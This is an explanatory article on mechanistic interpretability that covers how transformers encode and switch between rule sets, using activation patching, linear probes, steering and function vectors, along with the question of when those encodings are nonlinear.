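# How transformers switch between rule sets or contexts, and how to test for nonlinear mechanisms

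## What it takes for a transformer to follow more than one set of rules

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or other symbols such as the moves of a game) and outputs a score for every token that could come next. Its weights stay fixed after training, but the right continuation often depends on which rules are in force. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside trained networks, try to explain how one set of weights produces different answers to the same input.

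*Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) uses a simple case. The prompt contains a rule that numbers greater than 5 get the answer "dog" and all others get "cat", followed by eight worked examples and a new number. If the new number is 7, the correct answer is "dog". A second version of the prompt swaps the two animals, so the correct answer for 7 becomes "cat".

A rule conflict occurs when two rule sets give different outputs for the same input. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) asked language models for the capital of France after a false statement that it is London. An added instruction told the model either to ignore the statement, making Paris the right answer, or to rely on it, making London the right answer. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained small transformers on several variants of the board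 game Othello. The same list of moves can leave different pieces on the board and permit different next moves, depending on the variant. The context variable is the quantity inside the model that marks which rule set applies. The language models get it from the instruction, while the Othello models have to infer it from the moves.

### The parts of a transformer

At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which is hundreds of numbers long in small models and can run to tens of thousands in large ones. It begins as a vector that stands for the token itself. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. A standard layer does this twice, first with attention and then with an MLP (multi-layer perceptron):

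h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

At any depth, the residual stream is the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the stream does no processing of its own. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into scores for the next token.

Only attention heads move information between positions. Each head performs two separable computations. The query-key path determines which positions the head reads from. The head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position up to and including it, takes the dot product of the query with each key, and converts the results into positive weights that sum to one. The value path determines what the head copies. The head computes a value vector at each of the same positions,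 averages these vectors using the weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the product to the stream at the current position.

Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment on models with attention but no MLP layers to show how cleanly the two paths separate. If you run such a model once, store all its attention weights, and run it again with those weights held fixed, the output scores in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. The model's nonlinearity therefore comes entirely from where its heads read rather than from what they copy.

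MLP layers work on each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and applies a nonlinear function to that sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result scales a fixed vector, which the layer adds to the stream. Llama 3 and many other recent models use gated MLPs, whose neurons take two weighted sums of the residual stream, apply a nonlinear function to one, and multiply the results. In general, gating means that one signal controls how strongly another passes through by multiplying it.

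Transformers also rescale the residual stream before each of these steps, which is called layer normalisation. This is nonlinear too, because the scale depends on the vector. Most analyses simplify by treating the scale as a constant and folding it into the neighbouring weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does the same.

### Reading and changing activations

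Activations are the numbers a network computes on a particular input. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts whether a concept is present and affects the outputs tied to that concept. The simplest such structure is a direction. If a weighted sum of activations gives the value of a variable, the model has a linear representation of that variable.

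A linear probe tests whether a variable, such as which rule applies (standard or swapped), can be read linearly from a model's activations. Researchers record activations on many inputs, label each one with the variable's value, and train a linear classifier to predict the label. High accuracy on new inputs means that the information is linearly readable, but not that the model relies on it. Later layers may not use it, and the probe may have picked up something that merely correlates with the label. Training the same kind of probe on random labels gives a baseline for how much the classifier can achieve by its own capacity.

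A steering vector changes a model's activations as it runs. One common method computes the vector by averaging the activations over inputs that show a behaviour and subtracting the average over inputs that do not. The experimenter then adds a multiple of the vector to the residual stream. A consistent change in behaviour is evidence that the direction has a causal influence, though Barez and colleagues caution that the added vector may move several features at once or work through a route that the model does not normally use.

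Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs the second to confirm that the answer is "Rome". The experimenter then runs the second prompt again, replacing one activation with the corresponding one saved from the first. If the output moves towards "Paris", the copied activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts.

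The choice of prompts determines what patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that replacing a prompt about the Colosseum with its Italian translation would show where the model stores the language, while replacing it with a prompt about the Louvre would show where the model handles the landmark. To locate the context variable, the two prompts should have the same input but different rules.

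The direction of copying also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component whose output is right only if two earlier components, A and B, are both right. Copying A's correct activation into a run where both are wrong doesn't fix the output, because B is still wrong, but copying A's wrong activation into a correct run breaks it. An experimenter who tried only the first test would wrongly conclude that A isn't involved. The same mistake is possible when studying rule switching, where the answer depends jointly on the input and the context.

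### The two-rule task

The smallest version of the problem has an input x and a context c, each equal to +1 or −1. The right output is x when c = +1 and −x when c = −1. The prompts about dogs and cats have this form if x represents whether the number exceeds 5, c represents whether the rule is standard or swapped, and an output of +1 means "dog". Thavarasa and Sukumar used all four combinations of x and c in their experiments.

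| Rule | Number | c | x | Right output | a·x + b·c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 7 | +1 | +1 | +1 (dog) | a + b + d |
| swapped | 7 | −1 | +1 | −1 (cat) | a − b + d |
| standard | 3 | +1 | −1 | −1 (cat) | −a + b + d |
| swapped | 3 | −1 | −1 | +1 (dog) | −a − b + d |

The last column gives the output of a model that merely adds. Here the context is an additive switch: it shifts the output by the same amount whatever the input is. No choice of a, b and d makes the last two columns agree. The proof uses a quantity called the interaction contrast, which for any measured output f is

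f(x1,c1) − f(x1,c0) − f(x0,c1) + f(x0,c0)

where the subscript 1 stands for the value +1 and the subscript 0 for −1. Regrouped, it is the effect of changing the input in one context minus the effect of the same change in the other. The term comes from epidemiology, where *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* defines it for two risk factors of a disease. Medical trials that test two treatments at once use the same formula, and a value of zero there means, in the wording of *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, that "there is no additive interaction".

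For the right outputs the contrast is

1 − (−1) − (−1) + 1 = 4.

For the additive model it is

(a + b + d) − (a − b + d) − (−a + b + d) + (−a − b + d) = 0.

Two functions that agree on all four cases would have the same contrast, so the additive model must get at least one case wrong.

The additive model also fails if it only has to give the right word the higher score, as a language model does, instead of outputting exactly +1 or −1. Let f be the score of "dog" minus the score of "cat". To answer all four prompts correctly, f must be positive in the first and last rows of the table and negative in the middle two. The contrast adds the two positive numbers and subtracts the two negative ones, so it must be greater than zero. But any function that processes the input and the context separately and then adds the results, g(x) + h(c), has a contrast of zero no matter how complex g and h are,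 because each g term and each h term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

So a model that solves the task needs a nonlinear step that receives both the input and the context. MLP layers and attention can each perform this step, but the residual stream cannot, since it only adds vectors together.

Neuroscientists encounter the same problem in animal experiments and models of the brain. *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017) studies a task in which one stimulus requires a response and another does not, and a second context reverses the pairing. This task has the logical structure of XOR ("exclusive or"), which a single-layer feed-forward network cannot compute. *Inter-synaptic learning of combination rules in a cortical network model* finds the same structure in many contextual rules, where the response can be predicted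 only from the context and stimulus together.

Some nonlinear steps are not enough for a transformer to follow more than one set of rules. Elhage and colleagues found that in a transformer with a single attention layer, a head that raises the score of "mind" after "keep … in" and the score of "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". The words "in" and "at" affect how strongly the head attends to "keep", but not what it copies from there. Attention weights are never negative, so the head can strengthen or weaken a preference between "mind" and "bay" but cannot reverse it, and the two-rule task requires a reversal.

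A transformer can follow some sets of rules using addition alone. Suppose the context determines whether to use British or American spelling. In the British context, adding the same fixed boost to the score of every British spelling, whatever the sentence, makes the model choose "colour" over "color" wherever that word belongs, provided the boost is too small to make a British spelling win where some other word belongs. The two rules conflict because they continue the same sentence differently, but they differ only by a constant preference for certain outputs, so the interaction contrast is zero for each score. A nonlinear step is needed when the context changes the effect of the input, as in the example of swapping the two animals.

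### Encoding, use and combination

Researchers who report that a model "has a direction" for the current rule may mean several things, so it helps to ask separately whether the model encodes the context linearly, whether it uses that encoding, and which component combines the context with the input.

Probes test how a variable is encoded, and their results depend on how the researcher defines that variable. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example from a transformer trained on Othello games. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. The two-rule task shows how such a gap can arise. A piece that belongs to the player about to move is black on Black's turn and white on White's, so colour depends on ownership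 and turn just as the right output depends on x and c. A weighted sum of ownership and turn therefore cannot recover colour.

Steering and patching can test whether a model uses an encoding. Minder and colleagues found that changing activations along a one-dimensional subspace in a single layer switches the model between answering from the prompt and answering from what it learned in training. They found this subspace in a model fine-tuned on their task, but it also worked in the base model of the same family. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the encoding than probe accuracy alone would be.

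Finding this subspace does not explain how the model combines its signal with other information. According to Minder and colleagues, a model that solves their task has to retrieve "Paris" from its weights, retrieve "London" from the prompt, and choose between them. The subspace carries the signal for that choice, but another part of the network has to act on it. In the two-rule task, suppose the residual stream contains x times one vector plus c times another. Both variables then have perfect linear representations, and a steering vector can set c to either value. But every weighted sum of the stream has the form a·x + b·c + d, and the right answer does not, so it is not linearly readable until a later component computes it.

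Patching can narrow down where that happens. In the language model Gemma-3-4B, Thavarasa and Sukumar copied the residual stream at the last token from a source prompt into a receiving prompt, one layer at a time. When they copied it at layer 22, the answer depended on whether the number in the source prompt exceeded 5, but the rule still came from the receiving prompt. From layer 23 onwards, the answer matched the word that was correct for the source prompt. The model therefore seems to combine the rule with the result of the comparison at the last position, at about that depth. This locates the step without explaining the mechanism, and Barez and colleagues stress that a component with a strong causal effect may make up only a small part of the computation.

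### Four candidate mechanisms

The research covers four main candidate mechanisms. The model may encode the context as a direction in activation space, like the subspace that Minder and colleagues found. It may instead encode the context nonlinearly, so that no single direction captures it. For example, Lee and colleagues report that the days of the week lie on a circle in GPT-2 small. MLP layers may create a feature interaction, in which two features together have an effect that is not the sum of their separate effects. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a circuit in which two MLP layers combine a summary of the context with the current state to retrieve a memorised rule. Finally, the active rule may affect which positions an attention head reads from.

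These four explanations address two different questions. A direction and a nonlinear encoding are alternative explanations of how the model represents the context, while MLP interactions and attention explain how the context affects the way the model processes the input. A direction alone cannot fully explain how a model follows rules that reverse the effect of the input.

One circuit can also combine several of these mechanisms. An early layer might write the context as a direction that changes the query of a later attention head. That head would then copy information from a different position, and an MLP layer would turn it into an answer. The Othello models of Chawla and colleagues show a broadly similar division of labour. They represent the board in much the same way for every variant, so directions found with one game's probes can edit the board representation in another game almost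 as effectively as directions from that game's own probes. Information about which game is being played passes through a localised circuit in the middle layers, and steering that circuit changes which rules the model applies to an opening that is legal in both games.

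## The active context as a direction in activation space

The simplest explanation of how a transformer keeps track of the current rule is that one fixed vector marks it. In the two-rule task, the residual stream at some layer and position would then have the form

h(x, c) = r(x) + c·v

where v is the same vector for every prompt, c is +1 or −1, and r(x) is everything in the stream that does not depend on the rule. Two prompts with the same input and different rules would differ by exactly 2v. Adding 2v to the stream of a swapped-rule prompt would turn it into the stream of the matching standard-rule prompt, and the later layers would go on to apply the standard rule.

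Real activations fit this equation only roughly, so researchers test the weaker claim that changing c along v, without changing the rest of the stream, changes which rule the model follows on most inputs. The claim is most convincing when a single direction at a single layer works on inputs that were not used to find it.

A weighted sum of the stream with weights w recovers c only if w·v is not zero and w·r(x) is the same for every input. The best direction for reading c may therefore differ from v, the direction for changing it.

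### Three ways to find the direction

A steering vector is commonly computed as a difference of means, here the mean activation over prompts with c = +1 minus the mean over prompts with c = −1. If both sets contain the same inputs, r(x) cancels and the result is 2v. If the inputs differ, the vector also includes the difference between the two sets' average r(x).

A linear probe gives a second candidate, the weights that best classify prompts by rule. Suppose two coordinates of the stream hold c + s and s, where s is an unrelated quantity that varies between prompts. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives c exactly, so a probe learns weights proportional to (1, −1). The difference of means is (2, 0), because s averages out. If a prompt has c = −1, adding (2, 0) to its activation changes c to 1 and leaves s alone. Adding (1, −1) also changes c to 1, but it lowers s by 1. In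 this example, the difference of means is therefore better for switching the rule, although the probe's weights are better for detecting it.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared the difference of means with a logistic regression probe on 36 sets of questions about an AI assistant's behaviour, such as whether it prefers ten dollars now to a hundred in a week. For the behaviours that were hardest to steer, the two groups of activations overlapped along the difference of means, while the probe separated them almost completely. The probe's success proves little because Braun measured it on the same 1,000 activations used to train it. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, and a linear classifier can separate so few points in so many dimensions under almost any labelling.

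The third method searches for a direction by its effect on behaviour. Minder and colleagues take a source prompt and a target prompt that differ only in the instruction, with streams h_s and h_t. For a vector u of length one, they replace the target's component along u with the source's:

h̃_t = h_t − (u·h_t)u + (u·h_s)u

Researchers can look for a direction u that represents the active context by patching activations between two prompts. The patch replaces the activation's component along u with the component from the source prompt's run and leaves everything orthogonal to u unchanged. They freeze the model's weights and adjust u until the patched run gives the correct answer for the source prompt. Because u is trained to change the output on the training pairs, the real test is whether it also works on other pairs.

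### Answering from the prompt or from memory

Minder and colleagues' task suits this test well. An instruction tells the model either to rely on a false statement in the prompt or to ignore it. They score models by pair accuracy, which counts a question only if the model answers it correctly under both instructions. A model that always relies on the statement or always ignores it therefore scores zero.

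They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples and then looked for the layers that process the instruction. They patched only attention outputs at the last token, because information about the instruction can reach that position only through attention. Testing every subset of L layers would take 2^L runs, so they built up the set step by step, which takes a number of runs proportional to L. Copying the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 from either prompt in a pair to the other switched the answer.

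To test whether those layers deliver the answer itself or an instruction for later layers to act on, Minder and colleagues decoded the intermediate streams into words. The answer from the prompt ("London") kept a low probability until after layer 24, well past the patched layers. They also patched between prompts that had the same instruction but different answers, and neither kind of answer transferred effectively unless they included layer 24. They hypothesise that layers 12 to 16 write the instruction into the stream, and that later layers such as 24 read it and load one answer or the other.

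They then learned u at layer 16, deleted the instruction from the prompt, and set the stream's component along u to +6 to make the model answer from the prompt or −6 to make it answer from memory. Setting this one number at one layer reproduced most of the instruction's effect, with the fine-tuned model reaching 83% pair accuracy, compared with 95% with the instruction in the prompt.

The same direction also worked in versions of the model that had not been trained on the task. With it, the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 73% with no examples, far above its score with written instructions. The base model, which was not trained to follow instructions, scored 0% without examples, but with ten examples in the prompt it did better than the steered fine-tuned model. The direction was less effective in a fine-tuned version of the base model, perhaps because that version's weights differed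 most from those of the model in which the researchers found the direction.

The models also seem to use this direction without steering. Across model versions, the difference between the average values of u·h under the two instructions correlated with task accuracy at 0.908. Minder and colleagues found a comparable direction in Gemma-2 9B and another in Mistral-7B v0.3, and each carried over to other versions of the same model. The vectors were learned separately for each model family, so the finding that generalises across families is that such a direction exists.

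The switch works best when the model can copy its answer from the prompt. In arithmetic questions, models did better when the prompt stated a false result for the whole expression, such as (5+1)/2 = 7, than when it redefined one part, such as 5+1 = 8, and left the model to calculate the rest. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for a direction that selects between two sources of an answer than for one that changes how the model reasons.

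### Reasoning and recall

In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report a direction for a broader distinction, between reasoning and recall. They averaged the residual stream at the last token over reasoning questions, such as school mathematics problems, and subtracted the average over recall questions, such as naming a country's capital. In Llama-3-8B, questions' positions along this direction had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's ratings of how much reasoning they needed. The direction separated the two kinds of question across subjects, languages and answer formats.

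To test whether the vector plays a causal role, Hong and colleagues added a multiple of it for reasoning questions and subtracted a multiple for recall questions, after tuning the amount on separate validation data. In Gemma-2 9B, accuracy rose from 29.2% to 44.7% on the reasoning part of a broad exam benchmark and from 37.5% to 50.1% on the recall part. Most other gains across the four models and six benchmarks were smaller, and two were zero. Pushing the models away from reasoning reduced their performance more on mathematics problems with altered numbers than on the well-known originals, which the models may have partly memorised.

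This is weaker evidence for a context variable than Minder and colleagues' study. The two groups contain different questions, so the difference of means can include anything else that distinguishes them. There is also no rule conflict, since each question has one right answer however the model reaches it. In one experiment, Hong and colleagues selected 184 questions that Llama-3-8B had answered incorrectly and whose position on the direction did not match GPT-4o's rating. Moving the activations to the other side raised accuracy from 0 to 21%. But accuracy could only rise from 0, and any disturbance that changes answers will correct some of them.

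### Function vectors

Many contexts have more than two values. After "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a language model continues with "slow", but different examples would set a different task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a single vector can replace the examples. In the same year, Hendel, Geva and Globerson independently found a similar vector, the task vector, which is the average residual stream at the arrow tokens in one layer.

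Todd and colleagues build a function vector from the outputs of attention heads:

1. They run many prompts for a task and average each head's output at the last token.
2. They scramble the examples, giving each input a random answer, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. They rerun the scrambled prompts, replacing one head's output at a time with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
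4. They pick the heads with the largest average rise over all tasks, and sum those heads' average outputs for the task in question.

In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, they used ten heads and added the vector about a third of the way through the network, on prompts that contained only a new input. Average accuracy over six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and past tenses, rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the largest Llama 2 model it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model answers correctly after seeing ten examples, so they measure how much of the examples' effect the vector reproduces. Adding the average of GPT-J's whole stream, without selecting heads, gave only 9.5%. Heads can also be chosen without patching. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks them by how far their output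 on task prompts differs from their average output on ordinary text.

Some function vectors can be added and subtracted to combine the tasks they represent. Todd and colleagues took the vector for naming the capital of the first country in a list, added the vector for copying the last item, and subtracted the vector for copying the first. With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it saw ten examples instead. The same arithmetic for antonyms worked 7% of the time, compared with 25% with examples.

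Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues split task vectors into smaller parts in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (2025). They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large dictionary. Feeding a task vector straight into an autoencoder for Gemma-1 2B produced more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant. They therefore tuned the features' weights directly, rewarding correct answers and penalising the total weight. This removed about 70% of the active features without weakening the vector's effect.

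Some of the remaining features were task-execution features, which are active just before the model completes a task. One for antonyms is active on "and" in "hot and cold". Most of these features improve a single task, though translation tasks share a general feature and need another to specify the language. Kharlapenko and colleagues also found task-detection features, which are active earlier in the prompt, where an example has just completed the task. Disabling the detection features also disabled the execution features. Attention and MLP layers connect the two groups, so earlier computation that recognises the task produces the direction that steers the model.

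### One task, several vectors

A function vector depends on how the prompt specifies the task, as well as on the task itself. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted vectors from written instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city" and compared them with vectors from examples. The instruction vectors raised accuracy on bare inputs from below 20% to above 50% in the best models, but they came mostly from different heads than the example vectors. The 20 most influential heads for each type of prompt had seven in common in the Llama-3.2-3B models and four in the Llama-3.1-8B models.

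Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which suggests that they carry different information. But when Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice, some models did about as well, so part of the gain comes from a stronger intervention. Vectors from instruction-trained models greatly improved three of the base models but had little effect on the Llama-3.2 base models or made them slightly worse. The experiments cannot rule out a shared representation of the task that this method fails to find.

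In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) presented four models with seven relations, such as antonym and cause–effect, in three formats: open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in another language, and multiple-choice questions. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. The researchers then ranked attention heads differently, by how similar their outputs were across formats for prompts with the same relation. They call the summed output of the top heads a concept vector. In each model, none of the five best heads for concept vectors was among the five best for function vectors.

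To compare the two kinds of vector, Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B a prompt containing examples of antonyms, then examples of translation into French, then the word "salty". Without steering, the model gave a 49% probability to "sa", the start of the French "salé", and 2% to "sweet". The table lists the token whose probability rose most after they added an antonym vector.

| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
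|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French, open-ended | "su" (as in "sucré"), +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| English, multiple-choice | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector transfers the format together with the relation. The concept vector is much more consistent across formats, but it had almost no effect on a bare input, with no examples to introduce the relation. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one that is already in the prompt. In the linear account, v therefore depends on the prompt's format as well as the task, and the most format-independent direction is not the one that drives behaviour.

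### What successful steering proves

When steering works, the layers after the intervention must respond to v roughly as the linear account predicts. How they respond is a separate question. Suppose the stream is h = x·p + c·v, where p and v are perpendicular vectors of length one, and a later neuron multiplies two readings of it:

(p·h)(v·h) = x·c

This is the right answer to the two-rule task. Adding −2v to a standard-rule prompt changes c from +1 to −1 and the output from x to −x, so steering works perfectly. The encoding is linear and the intervention is an addition, but the vector takes effect through a multiplication.

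Minder and colleagues' switch also needs some kind of nonlinear step, because the same setting has to favour "London" for a question about France and another word for a question about Norway. An additive switch would favour the same words for every question.

Todd and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that function vectors work in a similar way. First, the vectors lose their effect sharply in late layers. The residual stream carries an added vector forward to the output, so a vector that acted only by direct addition would work at least as well near the end of the network as in the middle. Second, the words a vector decodes to do not fully explain its effect. The vector for capitals decodes to a list of capital cities, which could mean that it merely makes every capital more likely. To test this, they built a substitute vector that decoded to the same distribution over the whole vocabulary.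 It reached 29% accuracy, compared with 83% for the original. For antonyms the gap was smaller, with 40% for the substitute and 48% for the original, but a substitute that matched only the top 100 words reached 5%.

Steering can help distinguish an additive switch from gating if the experimenter measures its effect separately for each input. In the example above, adding −2v changes the output by −2 when x = +1 and by +2 when x = −1, whereas an additive switch would shift both outputs by the same amount. Averaging over the two inputs hides this difference, as does measuring the success rate only on prompts that all require the same answer.

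*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a similar test, which kept the underlying task the same but remapped its output labels. The unsteered models followed the new mapping, but the effect of steering did not reverse. It should have reversed if the vector set the task and left the rest of the model to work out the answer. The result looks more like a push towards particular output words, although the experiments do not establish what the vector does instead of setting the task.

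The vectors in that study were also much larger than the natural changes in the models' activations, so any large vector might have worked. In a Llama model, the function vector for the target task had a normalised effect of 0.82, and four other vectors of the same length had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In a Qwen model, the target vector scored 0.54, while three comparison vectors scored between 0.61 and 0.67 and a random one scored 0.18. Without those comparisons, the Qwen result would have looked like evidence for a task-specific direction. Swapping components between two real prompts, as Minder and colleagues do when they learn u, avoids part of this problem because each component has a value the model produced.

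### When steering fails

Most studies of steering reliability concern an assistant's attitudes and habits, so their failure rates may not apply to rule switching. Braun steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on the 36 behaviours and found that steering made the model less likely to give the intended answer on about a third of test questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

The equation h = r(x) + c·v suggests a way to predict these failures. Each pair of training examples, one with the desired answer and one with the opposite, gives an estimate of 2v, and all the estimates would agree if the equation held exactly. Braun found that the estimates pointed in similar directions for behaviours that steered well. They were widely scattered for behaviours that steered badly, with some at right angles to the average. Steering was also more reliable when the two groups of activations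 lay far apart along the vector relative to their spread.

Changing the training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun tried seven prompt styles, with and without instructions and examples, and obtained vectors for the same behaviour with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). No style was clearly best. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple an approximation for many behaviours, whose true representation is often nonlinear. The vectors would also vary if the questions in a set did not all measure the same thing.

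*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts failures by the state of the activations before steering. In the most common type, which makes up 30% to 90% of failures depending on the model family, the prompt's activations have a negative component along the steering direction. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model does not encode the concept for that prompt. This interpretation does not carry over to a variable with two opposite values, because a prompt under the swapped rule should have a negative component along v, and steering should be able to change it. In another 10% to 27% of failures, small disturbances to the activations had large effects later in the computation, and steering at such points had almost no effect.

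*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) traces fragility to the steering vector itself. It uses the matrix of second derivatives of a behavioural loss to measure how sharply the model's behaviour responds to small changes in the vector along each direction. Removing the few most sensitive directions from the vector barely changes its length or overall direction but makes its effect more robust without retraining. This gives a different explanation from Braun's for at least some failures: the model may have a usable linear direction, which the usual difference of means may estimate with a small but harmful error.

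## Whether the context could be encoded nonlinearly

Braun blamed unreliable steering partly on behaviours that models represent nonlinearly. If a model represented the context variable nonlinearly, a linear probe could miss it and a steering vector could fail to change it, even if the model always followed the right rule.

A model encodes the context nonlinearly if its activations determine which rule applies but no weighted sum of them does. In the two-rule task, suppose two coordinates of the residual stream hold s and s·c, where s is an unrelated quantity that is +1 on half of the prompts for each rule and −1 on the other half. The activations are then (1, 1) or (−1, −1) under the standard rule and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) under the swapped rule. Multiplying the two coordinates gives c, so the activations determine which rule applies.

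A linear probe can't recover the rule. The four activations are the corners of a square, with each rule at opposite corners, and a straight line can put at most three of them on the correct side, so a linear classifier can't exceed 75% accuracy. Linear regression gives both coordinates a weight of zero, and the difference between the two rules' mean activations is also zero. Steering with a fixed vector fails too, because switching to the swapped rule requires adding (0, −2) or (−2, 0) to the first activation but (0, 2) or (2, 0) to the second.

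The example works only because of s. If the model added one fixed vector for each rule, regardless of what else was in the residual stream, adding the difference between the two vectors would switch the rule. So a context with two values can be encoded nonlinearly only if the model's encoding of it varies with something else, such as the input or the position in the prompt.

One reason to expect models to avoid such encodings is that each neuron in the next layer starts from a weighted sum of the stream, so it can pick out a linearly encoded variable in one step. This argument comes from a 2022 paper that popularised the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions. An MLP layer can also compute a product such as s·(s·c) and write it back as a direction.

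### Encodings with several dimensions

By contrast, if the days of the week form a circle, with day k at (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)), the encoding is linear but two-dimensional, because each coordinate is a weighted sum of activations. Researchers disagree about what to call such circles. Lee and colleagues list the ones that Engels and colleagues found for days and months as counterexamples to the strong claim that every feature is a linear direction. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, count them as two-dimensional linear features.

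Copying both coordinates from one run to another changes the day, but adding a fixed vector can't move every day forward by one, because that takes a rotation. A context with many possible values, such as the language of the answer, could be encoded this way, and a search for one direction would find only part of the encoding.

A variable can also have its own direction and still be hard to read linearly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility, which researchers often treat as the same thing. Linear representation means that the activations are a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by the value of one feature. Linear accessibility also requires that a weighted sum of the activations recover each feature's value to within a small error. This is a stronger requirement because a model with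 more features than dimensions must let their vectors overlap, so other features can interfere with the recovered value.

Suppose there are m features, of which at most k are active at once. A nonlinear method can decode them from a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(m/k). Garg and colleagues prove that linear decoding needs at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) dimensions, and that on the order of k²·log m is enough. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed for nonlinear decoding and roughly quadruples those needed for linear decoding. A linear probe may thus fail because other features interfere, in which case a steering vector could still work.

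### The dispute over Othello

Probe results can suggest a nonlinear encoding when the model has a linear one, as happened with Othello-GPT. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained this transformer to predict legal moves in random games of Othello, then probed it for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of 20.4%, compared with 1.7% for probes with one hidden layer. The nonlinear probes didn't work on an untrained network, so they seemed to detect something the model had learned.

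Li and colleagues also adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probes decoded a different board. The model then made moves that were legal on the new board, even when no real game could have produced that board. This looked like strong evidence that the model encoded the board nonlinearly and used that encoding to choose its moves.

Nanda and colleagues found a simpler explanation later that year. Some neurons were active on every other move. A linear probe trained only on positions with Black to move was almost perfect on those positions, and with its output reversed, it also worked fairly well on positions with White to move. The model represented whether each piece belonged to the player about to move, rather than the piece's colour.

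If ownership and turn are each coded as +1 or −1, colour is their product, so a linear probe misses it just as it misses c in the example with s. Nanda suggested that the nonlinear probes had read the two variables and combined them. In several case studies, reversing the sign of the ownership coordinate made the model play as if the piece had changed sides.

Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, location, dataset and definition of the feature. Researchers who find no direction for the context should therefore try defining it differently. For example, if the rule changes partway through a prompt, a model with no direction for "swapped rule" might have one for "different rule from the last example".

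### Encodings based on magnitude

A case that has held up better comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry everything they remember in a single vector. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes experiments in which Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol's identity as a direction and its position as an order of magnitude. Csordás and colleagues called these "onion" representations.

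In a simplified version, symbols A and B have directions p and q, and the first three positions have scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A becomes 1.01p + 0.1q. The second symbol is A if the coefficient of p is 0.1, 0.11, 1.1 or 1.11, and B if it is 0, 0.01, 1 or 1.01. In increasing order, these values alternate in pairs between B and A, so no single cut-off separates them. But adding 0.1(q − p) always changes the second symbol from A to B, so a fixed vector can change a variable that no linear probe can read.

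Transformers have less need for such an encoding because attention heads can read earlier positions directly, so one vector doesn't have to hold the whole sequence. The result shows that training can produce nonlinear encodings, but it gives little evidence of how often transformers use them for context.

These examples support Yao and colleagues' argument that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims. A subspace, a probe's weights and a difference between activations are different mathematical objects, so evidence about one may not apply to another. The table applies this distinction to the encodings described so far.

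| Encoding | Can a weighted sum read it? | Can a fixed vector change it? | Does it have its own linear subspace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, with no interference | Yes | Yes | Yes, with one dimension |
| Circle of days | Yes, for any one day | Yes, from one given day to another | Yes, with two dimensions |
| Simplified onion | No | Yes, from one given symbol to another | No, it shares one with the other positions |
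| s and s·c | No | No | No, it shares one with s |

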